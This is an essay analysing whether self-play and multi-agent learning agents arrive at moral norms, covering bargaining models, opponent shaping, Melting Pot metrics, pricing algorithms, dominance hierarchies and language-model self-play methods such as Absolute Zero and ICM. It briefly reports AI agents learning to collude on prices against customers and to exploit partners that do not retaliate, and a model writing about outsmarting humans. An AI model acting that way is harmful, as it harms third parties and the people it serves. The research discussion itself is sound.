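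When agents meet at random, a population in which everyone demands 1/2 is stable. Everyone gets 1/2, while a newcomer that demands 2/3 gets nothing and one that demands 1/3 gets only 1/3.

A population split evenly between demands of 1/3 and 2/3 is also stable. The modest agents always get 1/3, while the greedy ones get 2/3 when they meet a modest agent, which happens half the time, and nothing when they meet each other, so they also average 1/3. A newcomer that demands 1/2 gets it from modest agents and gets nothing with greedy ones, so it averages 1/4. It does worse than both types and dies out, even though every agent would be better off if all of them demanded 1/2.

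The state a population reaches then depends on chance. *Bargaining with Neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms, 1999) simulated a finer version, the division of ten dimes, from 100,000 random starting populations. Equal division took over in about 62% of runs. About 27% ended in a mixture of demands for four and six dimes, and nearly all the rest ended in more unequal mixtures.

### One parameter of the matching

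Skyrms's main result requires one more assumption, that agents are somewhat more likely to meet their own type than they would be by chance. If a type makes up a share *p* of the population, its members meet one another with probability

*p* + *e*(1 − *p*),

where *e* runs from 0 (random meetings) to 1 (only one's own type).

In the unequal population, greedy agents now collide more often, so their share shrinks until the modest agents make up 1/[2(1 − *e*)] of the population. At that point a greedy agent again meets a modest one half the time, and both types still average 1/3. A newcomer that demands 1/2 also meets a modest agent half the time, and it meets another newcomer with probability *e*. Either meeting brings it 1/2, so it averages

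½(½ + *e*) = 1/4 + *e*/2.

This is more than 1/3 when *e* exceeds 1/6, so a few agents that demand equal shares can then take over. When *e* is below 1/6, the unequal population can survive indefinitely. The rewards and the possible demands are the same in both cases.

D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, ask why agents should tend to meet others of their own type. Family members may share genes and also spend time together, but Skyrms wanted an explanation that would also work for learning and imitation. If agents can choose whom they deal with, only those who demand 1/2 benefit from meeting their own type. Modest agents get the third they demand from anyone. Greedy agents have a reason to avoid each other because they get nothing when they meet.

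The next table shows the same calculation for these cases at *e* = 0.2. In every row, the agents already in the unequal population average 0.33.

| Who meets whom | A newcomer demanding 1/2 averages | Does it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone meets at random | 0.25 | No |
| Every type meets its own type more often | 0.35 | Yes |
| Only agents demanding 1/2 meet their own type more often | 0.30 | No |
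| As above, and greedy agents avoid each other | 0.25 | No |

D'Arms and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. With *e* = 0.2 for every type, the unequal state almost disappeared. The unequal state returned when only the agents demanding 1/2 sought each other out. When greedy agents also avoided one another, the range of starting populations that led to inequality grew by about 67%, and adding a penalty for being selective about partners increased it by a further 13%.

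*Reply to critics* (Skyrms, 1999) defends the general approach, arguing that the model represents imitation reasonably well and that the bargaining game is at least as important as the prisoner's dilemma for a theory of the social contract. Skyrms and Alexander offer a more specific answer to why agents should meet others of their own type. They placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each agent bargained with its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful one. Copying produces clusters of similar agents, so agents meet their own type without having to seek it out. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average.

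Alexander and Skyrms also tested which part of the set-up was responsible for the result. Replacing the rule "copy the best neighbour" with a gentler one made almost no difference. When they drew each agent's neighbours at random from the whole population in every generation, equal division won only 68–70% of the time. In 2000, Alexander replied to D'Arms and colleagues and sketched a theory of evolutionary explanation meant to avoid their criticisms.

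The grid is a good answer for communities where people deal with those they learn from, but a less convincing one for a market where a greedy trader can look for modest customers far away. In a self-play experiment, though, the question is more about design than history, because the designers decide whether agents live on a grid, meet at random or choose their partners.

Self-play usually doesn't correspond to *e* = 1, even though every partner is a copy. In ordinary self-play, each update holds the partner's behaviour fixed and favours the action that would have earned more against it. Against a copy that demands 1/3, that action is to demand 2/3. The update ignores the fact that the copy will change too, so the situation is closer to random meetings. But if the designers train several policies and keep whichever scores best against copies of itself, *e* is 1. A policy that demands 1/2 then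 earns 1/2, one that demands 1/3 earns 1/3, and one that demands 2/3 earns nothing. A team could therefore produce a norm of equal shares through how it chooses which run to publish.

A defender of self-play can point out that equal division does well under most of these procedures. Even when agents met at random in Alexander and Skyrms's simulations, it won more than half the time, whether they divided quarters, dimes or pennies. People who play this game in a laboratory also split equally. Nobody rewarded the simulated agents for equality, so this is probably the most impressive match between human norms and the behavior of simple learning agents.

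However, Alexander and Skyrms deliberately chose the easiest case of justice, in which neither party is needier or has a better claim to what is being divided. Fairness is harder to judge when one party baked the cake or hasn't eaten for two days. Equal division also succeeds in the model because two agents that each demand half claim the whole amount without exceeding it. It would succeed in the same way if equality had no moral importance.

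### Teaching a partner to reciprocate

Ordinary selfish learners often end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, as they did in Tennant and colleagues' experiments. Designers can change this by altering what an agent takes into account when it learns, without adding concern for others to its reward.

An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to increase its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats its partner's parameters θ₂ as fixed. In *opponent shaping*, the agent takes into account that the partner is learning too. One well-known version, called LOLA, increases

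V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂,

where Δθ₂ is the change that the partner's next learning step is expected to make and η is the size of that step. Since the partner learns from how the agent treats it, Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, and the agent can choose its behaviour partly for its effect on what the partner learns.

Suppose two agents remain selfish throughout, and one adopts *tit for tat*, which means that it cooperates first and then repeats whatever its partner did in the previous round. A partner that always cooperates gets 3 points a round, while one that always defects gets 4 points in the first round and 2 in each round after that. With a discount factor above 1/2, the partner does better by learning to cooperate, and the tit-for-tat agent then gets 3 points a round instead of 2.

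But an agent that can teach its partner to cooperate can also teach it to accept exploitation. It could defect every third round, and defect for the rest of the game if its partner ever defects (the second pattern in this section's first table). A patient partner that learns whatever earns it the most points will accept this, and the agent will average 3.33 points instead of 3. Whether opponent shaping leads to reciprocity or to exploitation backed by threats depends on whether the partner can resist, and so on whether the designers gave both agents the same ability to shape each other.

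LOLA also requires the agent to know or estimate its partner's reward and how the partner learns. More recent methods instead train the agent with a varied pool of partners, so that it learns to infer from a few moves what kind of partner it has. The designers then influence the result by choosing the partners in the pool.

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with each partner. All partners start by cooperating, but some play tit for tat and the rest always cooperate. An agent that always cooperates earns 30 points with either kind. It could instead test each partner by defecting in the first round and cooperating in the second. If the partner retaliates, the agent cooperates from then on and earns 4 + 1 + 8 × 3 = 29. If the partner does not, the agent defects for the remaining eight rounds and earns 4 + 3 + 8 × 4 = 39. If we ignore the incentive to defect near the end, testing partners earns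 more on average than always cooperating if fewer than 90% of them retaliate.

In a pool above that level, the agents would learn to cooperate with everyone and might look kind, but in a pool below it, they would learn by the same procedure to exploit anyone who doesn't retaliate. Successful reciprocity is not always admirable either. Two shops that learn to keep each other's prices high are colluding against their customers, who are not players in the game.

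## How evaluators turn behaviour into a moral verdict

A trained policy turns observations into actions. It does not contain the sentence "sharing is right", so a researcher who reports that the agents found sharing to be right is interpreting their behaviour. Someone has decided what to measure, how common a pattern must be to count as a norm, what to call it and which runs to describe, and then attributed an opinion to the agents. The designers' values can influence each of these steps.

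### What to measure

DeepMind's Melting Pot is a widely used set of test worlds for multi-agent learning. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 worlds and over 250 test scenarios. In each scenario, the agents under test (the *focal* population) meet agents they did not train with (the *background* population). The main score is the *focal per-capita return*, the average reward of the focal agents alone.

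Suppose researchers test two populations in the invented fishery, each time with four focal agents and two background agents.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch of each focal agent | 12 | 10 |
| Catch of each background agent | 3 | 10 |
| Focal per-capita return | 12 | 10 |
| Total catch | 54 | 60 |
| Smallest catch | 3 | 10 |

Population A wins on the main score and loses on the other two measures. Agapiou and colleagues chose the main score because it is easy to interpret and works in every world, whereas total reward, for instance, is always zero in a zero-sum game. They suggest also measuring the background agents' average reward, and how unequal their rewards are, before using the agents in practice. The main score is a reasonable way to compare learning algorithms, but a high score on Melting Pot is not a moral achievement.

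The choice of partners can also reverse a result. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes scores for the berry-planting game that Vinitsky and colleagues used. It compares an ordinary version of the learning algorithm OPRE with a "prosocial" version that learned from the whole group's reward. Among partners from their own training, the prosocial agents averaged 92.4 points and the ordinary ones 61.4. In one test with unfamiliar partners, the prosocial agents averaged 39.1 and the ordinary ones 140.3. An evaluator could use the first result to argue for concern for others, or the second to argue for selfishness.

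### Thresholds, names and selected runs

Woodgate and colleagues, who rewarded their RAWL·E agents for helping the worst off, count a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents have it on their lists of behaviours. Each behaviour consists of a condition and an action, such as "if my health is high, I have some berries and a neighbour is doing badly, throw a berry". With four agents, all four must have the behaviour, since three would be only 75%. Many human norms would fail this test, such as a norm against littering in a town where a quarter of the residents litter.

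The rule can also count a behaviour as a norm when it isn't one, because it doesn't take into account why the behaviour persists. One norm on the researchers' list is "if you have no berries, move". An agent that tries to eat or throw a berry it doesn't have loses points, so each agent has its own reason to move. People who open umbrellas in the rain also behave alike without following a norm.

Woodgate and colleagues call every norm that ends in "throw" cooperative, because throwing a berry helps another agent. In the version with separate plots, RAWL·E agents used these norms about 42 times on average, compared with about 26 for the comparison agents. The norms also scored higher on a measure called fitness, but this doesn't independently confirm the result, because fitness multiplies how often agents use a behaviour by its reward, and that reward includes the RAWL·E agents' bonus for helping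 the worst off.

Woodgate and colleagues justify their measures of success with moral theories: egalitarianism for low inequality, Rawls for the position of the worst off, and utilitarianism for total well-being. They are open about this, and it suits their aim of building considerate agents. But when they call the resulting societies fairer, they are applying philosophers' standards rather than any the agents developed.

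Selective reporting can create a finding even if no one disputes the measure or the name given to the behaviour. If a sharing norm emerges in one run out of five, a team that does ten runs has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). By reporting only that run, the team could describe it accurately and still make the norm seem typical. A team can also miss the norm by doing too few runs. Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per world, and three runs would miss such a norm about half the time.

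### Collusion, discrimination and dominance

Sharing and turn-taking are not the only patterns that learning agents develop. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each chose one of 15 prices per round, knew only the two prices from the round before, and received its own profit as reward. The algorithms could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude. The researchers measured the outcome by the profit gain

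Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the profit under ordinary competition and π_M the profit if the firms acted as one monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, Δ ranged from 70% to 90%.

High prices alone would not have proved collusion, because the algorithms might have failed to learn how to compete. Calvano and colleagues therefore removed the algorithms' memory, so that neither could punish the other. The profit gain fell to little more than the coarse price grid would produce by itself. They also forced one trained algorithm to undercut the other for one round. The other cut its own price in response, and in most cases both had returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. The punishment made undercutting unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

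The pricing algorithms' behaviour is a norm by the definition used here, and the evidence for it is better than for most norms of sharing. An admirer could easily describe it in moral terms, as restraint, punishment of greed and then forgiveness. After its forced price cut, the offending algorithm did not immediately return to the high price, and Calvano and colleagues remark that it is tempting to say it was taking part in its own punishment. Restraint in the invented fishery has the same structure, with fines in place of price cuts. We call the fishery's restraint conservation and the algorithms' restraint collusion because high prices hurt customers, who appear in the pricing simulation only as a formula for demand.

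*Statistical discrimination* means choosing people by a visible trait because it correlates with the quality one wants. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) studies it with a game in which six players pair up to row across a river and collect apples. Good partners paddle and bad ones flail. Every player is purple or teal and wears a badge that identifies it for one episode. Each learner trained with a community of 20 bots. Half the bots were purple and half were good partners, and the researchers varied how closely colour predicted which bots were good. They then tested the learner among new bots whose colour did not predict how they rowed.

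Write P with two subscripts for how often the learner shared a boat with each kind of bot: *p* or *t* for purple or teal, and *c* or *d* for cooperators (which paddle) or defectors (which flail). The discrimination index is

D = |P_pc − P_tc| + |P_pd − P_td| − |P_pc − P_pd| − |P_tc − P_td|.

A learner would score 40 if it rowed 20 times with purple cooperators, 20 times with purple defectors and never with teal bots. It would score −40 if it rowed 20 times with cooperators of each colour and never with defectors. The table shows the average scores for learners with and without a memory of earlier races.

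| Races per episode | Memory? | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| 8 | No | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| 8 | Yes | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Memory and repeated races reduced discrimination, but learners from highly biased communities kept choosing by colour even when it no longer predicted anything. This was a poor strategy even for collecting reward. In the researchers' theoretical model, with eight rounds and a 50% chance of picking a cooperator at first, an agent that always chooses by colour earns 12 points on average, while one that watches how everybody behaves earns 22.5. The learners' preference was a bias rather than a norm, because each learner trained separately among bots that had stopped learning, and no one punished it for choosing differently.

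Dominance hierarchies are closer to norms. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 populations of six agents in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In every episode the agents met in random pairs, and each agent saw only its opponent's identity before playing "hawk" or "dove". A hawk that meets a dove gets 5 points and the dove loses 2. Two doves get nothing, and two hawks lose 10 each. They count one agent as dominating another if it plays hawk in their meetings more often than the other does, by more than 55 percentage points.

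Each population settled into a stable hierarchy. Rachum and colleagues counted 248 distinct hierarchies, none of which appeared in more than three populations. An agent that defied a superior by playing hawk usually met another hawk, so both lost 10 points, which the researchers describe as a punishment or sanction. The hierarchies could also persist after members were replaced. When four untrained agents joined two experienced ones, the newcomers typically reproduced 80% of the original relationships among their four positions, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

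An evaluator who measured total reward would approve of this arrangement, because a hawk and a dove together earn 3 points while two doves earn nothing. But the agent at the bottom loses 2 points in every meeting and would be better off if everyone played dove. Taking turns would produce the same total and share it equally, but an agent that sees only its opponent's identity cannot tell whose turn it is.

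Rachum and colleagues also compared larger populations of agents with groups of mice, and found that in both, ties were rarest at the top and bottom of the hierarchy. They state that they chose the learning rate for this comparison to make the two as similar as possible, so the resemblance is partly a result of that choice. If a team adjusted its settings until its agents resembled decent people, that resemblance would also be partly a result of the adjustment.

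### Selection by label

None of these three teams presents its result as evidence that collusion, discrimination or rank is right. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call the behaviour they found an undesired bias. Rachum and colleagues think hierarchies could help AI systems avoid conflict but do not suggest that top-ranked agents deserve their position. But if the same methods had produced equal sharing, an enthusiast might well have called it independent support for equality.

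In *selection by label*, people use their own moral judgement to decide which emergent patterns count as moral norms and which count as bugs, biases or mere strategies. They then find that the patterns they labelled moral agree with human morality.

A short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose people approve of a share *a* of all the patterns that emerge, and evaluators set aside a share *d* of those that people disapprove of. Among the patterns that remain, the share that people approve of is

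*a* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)].

If *a* is 50%, the agents do no better than chance. But if evaluators set aside 80% of the unwelcome patterns, the reported agreement rises to 83%, and if they set aside all of them, it rises to 100%. Setting them all aside guarantees agreement whether or not the human view is true, so the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Silver plans to watch how simulated agents treat one another, and his team would make the same error if it counted kindness as a discovery and cruelty as a fault in the simulation.

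A defender can reply that the labels reflect real differences. Price collusion harms people who have no say in it, so we could trust emergent norms only when every affected party is a player. This restriction is principled and excludes the pricing result without appealing to anyone's dislike of high prices. But it does not exclude the dominance hierarchies, because all the affected agents were players. They also had the same rewards and learning algorithm.

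The defender could add another condition, perhaps that nobody may end up worse off than if everyone had yielded. That would exclude the hierarchies, but it is itself a principle of fairness. With enough such conditions, the agents can only confirm the principles already built into them. Fixing the conditions in advance, or having people judge the patterns without knowing the hypothesis, would prevent evaluators from adjusting the conditions to suit the results, but it would not make the conditions morally neutral.

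A witness can be reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others. A short-sighted neighbour may be wrong about faces but right about voices, and her poor eyesight explains the difference. We would need a similar explanation to trust self-play agents about sharing but not about rank, and our existing belief in sharing doesn't provide one.

### From avoiding punishment to moral reasoning

Even a fair count of all emergent norms would not show that the agents had made moral judgements. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that if a concept of fairness would resolve a social dilemma, agents that can represent that concept have an incentive to do so. That may be right, but agents can also split food evenly without any concept of fairness.

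Four different things might explain the same behaviour. The examples in the table come from the berry world of Köster and colleagues, where one taboo berry was poisonous and another was harmless.

| What the agent might be doing | What this would mean | Behaviour that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding punishment | It leaves taboo berries alone because eating them has cost it points | It eats them once it has learned to recognise when nobody can punish it |
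| Following a rule | It applies a general instruction not to eat taboo berries | It obeys when unobserved, and avoids a newly forbidden colour before anyone is punished for eating it |
| Holding the rule to be justified | It treats the rule as having a point, such as preventing poisoning | It resists the taboo on the harmless berry but accepts the one on the poisonous berry, although the penalties are equal |
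| Revising the rule for reasons | It changes the rule when the point no longer applies | On learning that the poison has gone, it stops punishing others, although punishing still earns it points |

The berry-world agents avoided taboo berries even when alone, so they were not merely reacting to the sight of other agents. But habit explains this as well as rule-following does, because training had lowered the value of approaching certain colours and had never taught the agents that being alone was safe. They also avoided the harmless taboo berry, so there is no sign that they understood that one rule had a purpose and the other did not.

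Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents infer explicit rules from others' behaviour, so they can more plausibly be said to follow rules, but they do not evaluate whether those rules are good.

Young children do seem to consider whether a rule is justified. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) reviews evidence that three- and four-year-olds resist rules from adults in authority that they think are unduly harmful or unfair, and give the harm or unfairness as their reason. Children of that age also try to stop others from doing wrong, and share their own gains to correct an unfair division. This is good evidence that they think some rules are justified and others are not, because all the rules come from the same authority. None of the self-play agents described so far has done anything comparable.

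Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks artificial agents could acquire a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. He doesn't think this requires human emotions, and points out that governments and companies can already hold themselves to norms without having feelings. An agent would need to represent other agents' goals, give those goals some weight of their own, and keep commitments.

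Railton's account offers some hope to defenders of self-play. He argues that learning to predict other people leads infants to represent the world from viewpoints other than their own, which moral judgement also requires. Agents that learn among other agents might be under similar pressure. But an agent can represent others' interests without caring about them, as a skilled swindler does. Railton notes that manipulative people can do well by exploiting a cooperative community, although he doubts that they could build one.

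He also suggests that artificial systems might learn ethically relevant features from human interaction, the way language models learn grammar from text. That could be a promising way to produce a moral reasoner, but not an independent one, because human interaction is full of human moral data.

Evaluators can sometimes look inside an agent to settle questions that they can't settle from its behaviour alone. Each of Calvano and colleagues' pricing algorithms is a table of 3,375 estimates of future profit, with a row for each of the 225 pairs of previous prices and a column for each of the 15 possible new prices. Researchers can read from the table what the algorithm would do in every situation it could face, and nothing in the table could serve as a view about fair dealing.

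Large neural networks are harder to interpret. Researchers could look for an internal signal that represents harm to a neighbour, alter it, and see whether the agent's attitude to a rule changes while its forecast of its own reward stays the same. That result would be evidence that the agent responds to harm as such. It would not show whether the designers had built that response into the reward, as Tennant and colleagues did for the utilitarian agents in their experiments.

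### Agents that invent their own signals

If agents could explain themselves, evaluators would have to guess less. In research on *emergent communication*, designers give agents symbols with no fixed meaning and reward them for using the symbols successfully. In a typical game, one agent sees which of two pictures is the target and sends a symbol to its partner, which has to choose the right picture. Both score if the partner succeeds. The agents choose symbols at random at first, but training reinforces the choices that work, and the agents develop a shared code.

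Such codes are easy to misinterpret. In 2018, Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni showed that agents trained on this kind of game with photographs could also play it with images of random noise. Their symbols therefore did not simply name the objects in the photographs, though a human observer might have assumed they did. Agents may also appear to converse when they are not responding to each other's messages. Ryan Lowe and colleagues reported in 2019 that an agent's messages can carry information about its next action even when its partner is unaffected by them.

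Suppose the agents in the fishery start emitting a signal just before they fine an overfisher. A researcher might translate it as "that is wrong", but it could equally mean "I am about to fine someone" or "come and collect some fish". To find out, the researcher could broadcast the signal when nobody has overfished. If the others then fine whichever agent is nearest, the signal is a call to attack. If the agents use it for many kinds of harm, including harms that nobody fines and harms that benefit the sender, "wrong" becomes a more plausible translation.

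The researcher would still do the translating, so selection by label could return. Training also preserves signals that raise reward, and a threat or a lie can do that as well as a good argument can. A signal would be stronger evidence of reasoning if, without any threat or promise, it led another agent to give up a profitable rule by conveying something about the rule's effect on others.

### Is this standard too strict for humans?

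A defender can object that nobody observes moral judgements directly in people either. We infer them from what people do and say, and Railton's evidence about children is entirely behavioural. Demanding more from machines would be a double standard.

This objection is right that we shouldn't deny that an agent makes judgements merely because we can describe its mechanism, since a complete description of a person's neurons would not show that she had no moral opinions. But the same standard gives different results for children and the pricing algorithms, because children question authority and offer reasons, while the algorithms only change their prices. We also have evidence about people besides their behaviour, since each of us knows what it is like to think an action wrong, and other people are built much as we are.

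Profit forecasts explain everything the pricing algorithms would do, so crediting them with a moral opinion adds nothing to the explanation. We might not be able to tell whether the same is true of a large network trained in a complex environment. That uncertainty may be a reason to treat such an agent with caution, but it is a weak basis for relying on the agent as a source of evidence about morality.

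Researchers can also study such agents without regarding them as reasoners, as biologists study the pecking order of hens. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four, which is relevant to market regulators. When Rachum and colleagues made it harder for agents to recognise their opponents, the dominance relationships weakened. Findings like these are about when norms arise, and a person can use them in a moral argument.

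Rachum and colleagues' agents had the same learning algorithm, options and rewards, yet they formed stable hierarchies, in a different order in almost every population. A hierarchy's stability is therefore poor evidence that those at the top are the most able. This weakens the argument that a social hierarchy would not have lasted unless the most able people were at the top, whether or not the agents have any opinion about rank. Researchers who use agents to test arguments in this way have no reason to leave out the norms that people dislike.

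## Self-play that starts from a language model

A language model can state a moral opinion and argue for it, whereas evaluators have to guess what a fishing agent's behaviour means. Several recent methods improve language models through self-play, and some of their names suggest they use no human data. If one of these methods worked for morality, it might produce a model that has AlphaZero's independence and can explain its verdicts.

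The names describe only the last stage of training. AlphaZero began with random parameters, whereas these methods begin with a model that has finished *pretraining* on human writing. Researchers call it a *base model* until a company trains it further as a chatbot. Its pretraining text includes novels, court judgments and many arguments about who behaved badly.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that writes its own programming exercises. Training starts from a base model and one example program, which returns its input unchanged.

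1. The model looks at some of its earlier exercises and proposes a different one, usually a short program and an input for it.
2. A *code executor*, which is ordinary software for running Python programs, runs the proposal. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The same model tries to solve the exercise with one part missing. It may have to predict the output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write the program from examples of what it does.
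4. The executor checks the answer, and a correct one earns 1 point. The model also earns a reward for the exercise itself, equal to 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, or nothing if all of them succeed or all fail. An exercise that it solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75.
5. Training adjusts the model to earn more in both roles.

The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, and on coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Overall, the model did better than comparable models trained on thousands of human-written problems.

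"Zero data" here means that nobody wrote the training exercises or their answers. The published algorithm still requires a pretrained language model, and the gain from self-play depends heavily on which model is used. A code-specialised model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points overall, while one with 14 billion gained 13.2. A general model from a different family, Llama, gained 3.2. Self-play seems to build on abilities the model learned in pretraining. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) also lists a pretrained model as a requirement, along with a reward function.

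This inheritance does little harm in programming. Python determines what a program outputs, so the executor can correct mistakes the model picked up from human writing. It does not correct anything else the model picked up. While working on an exercise, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Training with the executor is unlikely to have produced that idea, so it probably came from pretraining.

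### Replacing the code executor

An unreviewed blog post, *Moral-Absolute-Zero Reasoner (MAZR)*, proposes to extend this loop to morality. It reports no results. The model would invent a dilemma, such as whether a doctor may kill one healthy person to save five patients, and then try to answer it. Since Python cannot check the answer, the proposal replaces the executor with a set of fixed prohibitions and a *preference model*, which scores answers by how well they fit human moral judgements. The reward for an answer is

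reward = *h* · *m*,

where *h* is 0 if the answer breaks a prohibition and 1 otherwise, and *m* is the preference model's score, between 0 and 1.

The preference model would learn from several public collections of human moral judgements and from the verdicts of another language model that applies a written list of principles. If the preference model scored "no" at 0.9 and "yes" at 0.2 in the doctor's case, training would push the language model towards "no", however good its argument for "yes" was. Pointing out a moral error shared by most people would probably get a lower score. The probability *s* that this design merely reproduces the human view is close to 1, although the post describes the model as "truly learning from scratch".

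The proposal's simplest stage does have a checker comparable to Python. Given the rule "Do not steal" and an agent that takes something without permission, a theorem-checker can determine that the agent did wrong. But the designers supply the rule, and the checker cannot check whether the rule is good.

Designers could instead drop the human labels and let the model judge its own arguments. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to confirm that a person in each could fulfil either of two duties but not both. A small language model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers at a time, each from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism. It then compared every pair of answers, in both orders, and answers that won more comparisons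 earned more reward. The logic program could not determine which duty mattered more, so that depended only on the model's own preferences.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the accepted moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

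The model became more consistent but no better at judging. Of the wording features that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tracked, the reward most favoured words such as "must" and "should". They trained one small model, once per set-up, so a larger one might do better. The model moved away from the accepted morals of fables, as an independent thinker might, but it also became more likely to accept the user's account of a problem, which does not look like independence.

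Human moral data entered this experiment even though no person rated the answers. The dilemmas came from novels, and the assigned theories came from philosophers. The model had also learned from human writing what a good argument sounds like. In a separate test on human-written arguments, its judgments matched those of human raters on 78.5% of the pairs for which it had a stable preference. It is sensible to want a judge of arguments to agree with people, but that agreement also brings human opinions back into the reward.

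### Moral opinions without human labels

Another approach asks a base model for its moral opinions without giving it any human answers to learn from. The method, *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM), comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together, by maximising

*U* = α · Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other labelled examples) − *I*.

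Here *y*ᵢ is the label for claim *x*ᵢ, *P* is the probability the base model assigns to that label given the other labels, *I* is the number of logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between *P* and *I*. The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and keeps a change if it raises the score. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it escape a bad start.

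Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, four labellings are free of contradictions. One of them marks honesty and correct code as more harmless, and another marks lying and cheating as more harmless. Both are logically consistent, but ICM selects the first because the base model, having learned from human writing how people use the word "harmless", assigns it a higher probability.

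*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral questions with four base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. On 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements about everyday conduct, ICM was at least 81% accurate with every model. With direct prompting instead of ICM, Llama 70B reached about 75% and Llama 8B was barely better than chance.

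They also used ETHICS, a set of scenarios that covers several moral theories. The paper gives the sample size as 2,024 in one place and 4,096 in another. The next table shows some of the results.

| Subject | Base model | Prompted directly | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | Llama 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Everyday morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and justice | Llama 8B | about 58% | 80% |
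| Duties and justice | Llama 70B | just under 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 70B | 76% | 82% |

Models trained on human labels were still more accurate than ICM's own labels on ETHICS. After further training on the ICM labels, the base models matched the models trained on human labels on most tasks.

"Accuracy" in these tests means agreement with people. Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote and labelled the short ETHICS scenarios, and the dataset excludes ambiguous ones. A model therefore scores well by predicting human opinion where humans largely agree. The Norm Bank includes the everyday-morality part of ETHICS, so success on one is not independent of success on the other.

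A third test measured how often the models denied that various groups have the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The failure rate averaged 11.97% for base models, 9.85% for chatbots and 4.1% with ICM. But half the statements are about whether a group *has* a right, and half are about whether it *should have* it. All the models failed much less often on the *should have* statements, so some of the other failures may have been accurate reports of how the world treats people.

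Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent capacities for moral reasoning, and they present ICM as a cheaper way to align AI systems with human values. Their results are good evidence that pretraining stores human moral patterns that a model can apply to new cases, but not that the model arrived at those patterns independently. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the search for coherence as unsupervised, but the whole process, including pretraining, as "semi-supervised".

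Wen and colleagues demonstrated this dependence with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They did not tell the model about this preference, and ICM did no better than chance because nothing in the base model connected the sun with quality. ICM would likewise fail to find any moral truth that had left no trace in human writing.

A defender's best reply is that ICM can outperform people. In judging which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM was right about 80% of the time and human annotators 60%. Perhaps it could also find moral truths in human writing that most humans have missed. But a writer's gender influences the writing whether or not readers notice, and the answers could be checked against the writers' own reports. For the comparison to hold, moral facts would have to influence what people write by some route other than their moral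 opinions. Descriptions of suffering might be such a route, since a slave's account of a whipping records the pain even if the reader approves of slavery. A model would still need a reason to count that pain against slavery, and coherence with a slave-owning society's writing might not provide one.

A coherent set of labels can also track the wrong property. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods for labeling whether statements in a political dataset were factually correct. All but one produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. If a model similarly mixed up "morally wrong" with "unpopular" or "left-wing", the labels could be very coherent without identifying what is morally wrong.

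### Conventions among language-model agents

Groups of language models can also form norms. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported an experiment in which language model agents met in random pairs and each picked a name from a list. They gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't, and they remembered only their own recent rounds. Populations settled on one name without central coordination. Some populations strongly favoured a particular name even when individual agents showed no preference for it, and a committed minority could sometimes overturn an established choice.

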